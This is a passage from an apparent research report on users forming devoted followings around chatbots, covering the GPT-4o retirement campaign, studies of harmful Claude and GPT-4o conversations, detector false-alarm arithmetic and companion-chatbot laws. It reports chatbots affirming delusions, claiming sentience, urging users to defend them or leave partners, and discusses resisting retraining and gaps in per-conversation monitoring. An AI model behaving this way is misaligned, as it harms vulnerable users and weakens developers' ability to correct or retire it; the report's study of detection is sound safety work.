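| Motive | Lai, share of all posts | Wu, share of posts that gave a reason |
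|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 27% | 37% (trust and continuity of the relationship) |
| Lost choice | About 23% | 29% (users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision) |
| Practical dependence | 13% | 11% (personalized support and shared history) |

Other common reasons in Wu's data were the model's style (31%) and the lack of an equal substitute (28%). Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

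Both sets of percentages are shares of posts, not of people. In Lai's data, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one of them wrote 79, so a few very attached users could shift the results. Sampling one post at random from each account would prevent this. Wu's coding is provisional because only one person has checked it so far, and that check covered only the coding of reasons in 200 posts.

### Whether later models were less empathic

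Many campaigners said the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

Average empathy scores did not differ significantly among GPT-4o (8.73), o4-mini (8.80) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-recognition score dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

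This result doesn't refute the campaigners, because GPT-5-mini is not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o, and the test used the programming interface, which can behave differently from ChatGPT. Every average was close to 9, which left little room on the scale for a difference to appear. The scoring tool belongs to Michael Keeman's own company, and no people rated the replies.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that users remembered its best moments, but they did not test this. Users may instead have missed a particular character they knew, in which case a more empathic but unfamiliar model would not have consoled them. A blind test could help, in which former GPT-4o users talk to the old and new models without labels, say which they prefer, and guess which is which. If they could not tell the models apart, most of the attachment would be to the name and the history.

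### How the campaign scores as a following

Loyalty was high among those who took part. GPT-5 was available in the same app, yet only 2% of the posts in Wu's data were mainly about alternatives. But posting takes little effort, and neither study counted actions that require more commitment, such as canceling a subscription. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's data are also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, most of whom seem to have accepted the change without public complaint.

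Community among the campaigners was moderate at best. People circulated petitions and used a common hashtag, and 11% of the posts were mainly about collective action. But almost half of the replies in Lai's data went to OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, so campaigners were often addressing the company rather than one another. Users of the Replika forums may have had stronger ties. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes years of Reddit discussions in which users gave one another advice about their relationships and tips on using the app.

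The campaign scores close to zero on obedience, since neither study reports that GPT-4o asked anyone to protest. This is weak evidence that it never did, because both studies covered public posts and not private chats. Some spiralism personas did encourage users to campaign for AI rights. Evaluators could ask campaigners to share their chat logs from the days before their first post, and check whether the user or GPT-4o first suggested protesting.

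Persistence is the most impressive of the four. People posted on 241 of the 243 days that Wu studied. But the campaign could have lasted that long even if individual members came and went. For most of the period, members also had either the model or some hope of getting it back. Wu's data end 46 days after the final retirement, when posting had declined but not stopped. The share of accounts active in August that were still active in March would be a better measure of persistence, and could probably be calculated from Wu's data.

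### Consumer protest or preview

The campaigners mostly asked for what angry customers usually ask for: the old product back, more choice, better notice and an explanation. Coca-Cola drinkers also objected to New Coke in 1985, so a protest like this does not by itself show that a product cultivated a following. Only 12% of the posts with demands in Wu's data concerned rights and welfare, and that category combines the welfare of AI with that of its users.

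The campaign can also be read as a preview of users defending an AI system against its developer. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes attachment itself a safety concern. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025. Four months later, users pressed the company to keep the model, and it stayed available for another six months. In nearly a thousand posts, users asked for lasting access, in some cases through the release of the model's weights, which would have put it permanently beyond OpenAI's control.

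The first reading better explains the campaigners' motives, and the second correctly describes the campaign's effect. A company under pressure from its users may delay retiring a model whether they are attached to it, inconvenienced or just annoyed. But OpenAI did eventually retire the model, despite louder protests than before, so the campaign is evidence only that users can delay a developer's decision.

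The two readings also predict different responses to bad news about a model. Before retiring its next model, a developer could tell a random half of the users about a serious, well-documented flaw in it, such as a failure to notice when teenagers are in danger. If the users are mainly customers, many of those told should lose interest in keeping the model. If they are defending a companion, they are more likely to dispute the evidence or blame the company for publishing it.

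## Warning indicators in deployed systems

Signs that some users are devoted to a model may appear in the developer's chat logs months before any protest. Two studies from 2026 looked for such signs in real conversations. One sampled ordinary use, and the other examined people who had already come to harm.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025 to find those that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions they would regret.

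Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and kept about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one on seven scales from none to severe and summarized the behavior. Software grouped similar summaries, which let the researchers study common patterns without anyone seeing users' words.

Three of the scales rate the risk itself, and the other four rate conditions that might increase it. Anthropic gives the severe rates for these four in its own account of the study:

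| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Defers to the AI on one subject | Regularly ranks its judgment above their own | Submits to it as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | Enjoys a pleasant routine with it | Feels it understands them better than anyone | Can't say who they are without it | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | Checks with it out of habit | Has trouble functioning without it | Can't get through a day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
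| Vulnerability | Is under stress but coping | Is in acute distress or upheaval | Is in crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |

The most common severe risk was reality distortion, in which the model confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

Severe authority projection (1 in 3,900 conversations) was unexpectedly more common than moderate (about 1 in 8,500), probably because the scale counts titles such as "Master" as severe, so role-play skips the moderate level. Only 539 conversations reached either level. In the second most common pattern among them, users put themselves above the AI and made it call them master, which the scale should have scored as none. The true severe rate is therefore probably lower than the measured one.

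The other rates are also rough. On 50 test conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But only about 1,140 conversations were rated as severe reality distortion, or 1% of those that passed the first screen. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed, about half of the severe cases would be false, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. The screen also missed relevant conversations. In a separate check, it discarded 12% of those it should have kept.

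Some users gave signs of actual harm, such as writing that they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Among the risky conversations, these signs were more common when any of the four conditions was more severe, and authority projection and attachment had the largest associations. Those two scales are the closest to obedience and loyalty, so this is the study's most useful result for research on followings. However, the same model rated both the conditions and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have raised both scores.

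Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of risky conversations more often than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, but stayed above average among users who had adopted a false belief. A company that tracks only satisfaction scores would therefore miss the problem, and one that trains its model on them could make it worse. The share of risky conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

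### Chat logs from people who became delusional

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people whose use of chatbots had hurt them psychologically, many of whom belonged to a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message.

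| Sender | What the message did | Average share of the sender's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% |
| Chatbot | Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot | Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot | Claimed to understand the user as others did not | 7.7% |
| User | Expressed friendship for the chatbot | 21.6% |
| User | Treated the chatbot as a person | 18.7% |
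| User | Showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| User | Expressed romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% |

Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the AI system expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same point. Affection may keep people talking, or people may become affectionate when they already have time for a long conversation.

The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, and many contented users of companion apps might produce similar figures. Moore and colleagues warn against using the codes to decide who is delusional.

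The logs contain a few hints of how a following might begin. One participant tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Several feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some invented rituals and coded messages to preserve it. One came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and wrote about killing the company's employees. Across the logs, users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7% of them. But only two participants sent more than four such messages, so that percentage is based on very few people.

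### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, treats emotional reliance on AI as a safety concern alongside psychosis and self-harm. As Platformer reported, the company estimated that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users (0.15%) showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That appears to be its latest estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million, which would mean at least 1.35 million people if the rate had not changed.

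OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so their rates are not directly comparable. Suppose each Claude user has ten conversations a week. If severely attached users show their attachment in all ten, 1 in 1,200 users is severely attached, or 0.08%. If they show it in only one of the ten, the rate is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The actual rate may be closer to 0.08%, because MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users.

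### Signs in the model, the user and the group

Nobody has yet tested whether any of the signs below predicts a following. Most of the signs in models and users come from chat logs. The signs in groups come mainly from spiralism, the GPT-4o campaign and research on older movements.

| Level | Sign | Where it has appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claims a special mission | Chatbots described an "awakening" and told users their ideas were historic (Moore and colleagues) | The user asked for a story |
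| Model | Discourages outside ties | Claude called partners "toxic" and told users to leave them (Sharma and colleagues) | The partner is abusive |
| Model | Asks people to defend it | Chatbot personas encouraged users to campaign for AI rights (Lopez) | The user asked for arguments against retiring a model |
| User | Seeks permission | Users asked Claude whether they might eat or sleep (Sharma and colleagues) | Role-play, or help with a chaotic day |
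| User | Gives up relationships | Users rejected human partners in favor of Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | A bereavement, a move, or a preference for living alone |
| User | Acts at real cost | Users lost money and ended relationships over beliefs that Claude had confirmed (Sharma and colleagues) | People make sacrifices for many things they value |
| Group | Recruits | Users spread prompts for "awakening" other people's chatbots (Lopez) | Recommending a product they like |
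| Group | Shares doctrine | Users posted manifestos that their chatbots had written (Lopez) | Fan fiction |
| Group | Punishes doubt | Long-lasting communes used public criticism of members (Kanter) | Moderators removing people who mock members |
| Group | Mobilizes against changes to the system | Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o (Lai, Wu) | Customers wanting their old product back |

Signs from different levels are stronger evidence together than several signs from one level. A user who calls the model "Master" may be playing a game, but this is less likely if the user has also quit a job and recruited two friends. The user may be obeying the model if it suggested quitting before the user mentioned it, but if the user raised the idea first, the model may only have agreed, as the chatbot Sarai did with Jaswant Singh Chail.

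Some behavior is weaker evidence, such as the manipulative goodbyes of companion apps, which may do no more than lengthen a session.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves someone whom an AI system is drawing into a following. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of these conversations, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly ignores 95% of the others. In a million conversations:

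- 1,000 are true cases, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are not, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 49,950.

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms (1.8%) are correct. Specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half the alarms to be correct.

Real detectors may do worse. In a check on randomly chosen messages, Moore and colleagues' coding model found 19 of the 25 matches that most human raters saw (76%) but also flagged 30 of the 255 non-matches (12%). This means 39% of its flags were correct, in logs where the behavior was common. If there were only 1 true case in 1,000, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.6% of flags were correct.

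A second check helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another test with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would keep 810 of the 900 true alarms and about 2,500 of the false ones, so 24% of the remaining alarms would be true. But a second model given the same text will probably misclassify the same jokes and stories. Different evidence, such as what the user does in the following weeks, would work better.

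Human reviewers can't read every alarm from a large service. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a big chatbot. That volume would produce about 5 million alarms a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take some 53,000 people working eight-hour days.

A company could instead ignore individual alarms and watch the total for trends, but the total is very sensitive to small changes in the detector's error rate. If specificity slipped from 95% to 94.9%, perhaps because of new slang, a million conversations would produce 999 more false alarms. The company might conclude that the problem had doubled when it hadn't changed. It should have people check a fresh random sample whenever the model, the detector or the users change.

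### What one conversation can't show

One participant in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots in 984 conversations over 583 days. The median conversation had 31 messages, about one four-thousandth of the total. Someone reading a single conversation could not tell whether the user had gone from asking for advice to asking for permission. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

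Group-level change is even harder to detect. If forty people each ask a chatbot to polish the same creed, each conversation looks like creative writing. Reviewers would have to compare accounts to find the shared text, and they still wouldn't see what members say to one another on outside forums.

To catch slow change, a monitor could compare users with their own past. One standard method keeps a running total:

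S(this week) = the larger of 0 and S(last week) + x − μ − k

Here x is the number of times the user asked permission this week, μ is that user's earlier weekly average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. If k is 0.5 and a user's average rises from 1 to 2, the total grows by 0.5 a week and reaches an alarm level of 4 after eight weeks, although no single week looks unusual. The method also flags people who are going through a divorce or starting a demanding job, so its alarms need the same caution.

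Linking conversations in this way would require the company to keep identifiable records for months. Anyone who stole these records or obtained them by court order could learn about users' health, faith and sex lives. Linking users to one another is riskier, because a record of who shares a belief would also help a government find members of a banned church or a trade union.

Companies can reduce these risks by storing weekly scores rather than text, deleting the scores after a few months, and reporting a shared text only when at least 50 accounts use it, though this last rule would miss a dangerous group of a dozen. A panel of users who volunteer their logs would avoid most of the privacy problem, but the most devoted users might not join. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies also give independent researchers anonymized data on harm, including borderline cases.

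### Telling devotion from religion, friendship and courtesy

Sharma and colleagues instructed the rating model not to count politeness, gratitude or heavy use as authority projection, nor a romantic relationship with the AI unless the user explicitly places the AI's judgment above their own. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply across cultures. The patterns rated severe include titles such as "guru" and "Shifu", and phrases such as "may this subordinate ask", which could be courtesy in translation or an imitation of historical drama. The researchers checked the ratings only on English conversations, so nobody knows how often the model misclassifies respect as submission in other languages.

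Imagining a priest or a close friend in the AI's place is one way to judge these signs fairly. A woman who consults her priest before big decisions, gives a tenth of her income to the church and invites her neighbors to services shows three of the signs in the table. Few people would want anyone to intervene unless the church had also deceived her or pressured her to stay, and the same standard can apply to an AI system.

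Evaluators should also measure false alarms separately for religious users, by running the detector on prayers, sermons and affectionate letters. If it wrongly flags 5% of all conversations but 20% of religious ones, believers face four times the usual risk of an unwarranted intervention.

### What to do about an alarm

Warning signs in the model's behavior are the easiest to act on, because the developer can correct the model without accusing any user. If a new version claims a special mission twice as often as the last one, the developer can retrain it or delay its release without knowing whom it affected. If a model asks people to help it avoid retraining, the developer should restrict it and investigate immediately, even if nobody has complied, since help from one insider may be enough.

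When 1.8% of alarms are correct, an unreviewed alarm justifies only steps that would do little harm to users flagged by mistake. For example, the model can hand a decision back to the user or suggest talking to a friend. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks, and in February 2026 it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. A trusted contact could help an isolated user, but a devoted member of a group might name another member.

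A person needs to review the chat before any intervention that is more intrusive. Moore and colleagues found that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, which suggests that hotline numbers alone are not enough for everyone. They propose that crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation.

A company that finds a devoted group should be slow to ban its members, since banning them could confirm their belief that the company is an enemy. It can announce changes in advance, explain them and talk to the forum's moderators, while dealing separately with anyone who makes threats. If a person or a state is running the recruitment, the company can close the operator's accounts and tell members who ran them.

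### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It targets systems that mimic human behavior and interact with users across multiple sessions, according to Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd in *SB 243*. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect and address suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly tell them that they are talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

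Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on January 1, 2027. Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don't Forget, I'm Not a Human* lists what they share with California's law: disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, crisis referrals, protections for minors, and a right for individuals to sue. Companies must also publish annual reports on their crisis referrals. Gluck's *Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that California and Washington define companion chatbots by their capabilities, while Oregon uses a narrower definition based on their behavior.

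Washington's law comes closest to covering the model-level signs. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that it restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship.

These rules focus on minors, suicide and the bond between one user and one chatbot. An adult who gave their savings to a chatbot's cause and recruited friends for it, without mentioning self-harm, would probably trigger none of the crisis duties, and the case would not appear in the annual reports. States could require those reports to include how often a chatbot, unprompted, asked adults for money, secrecy or help on its own behalf. A company could estimate this frequency from a random sample of single conversations, without tracking anyone over time.
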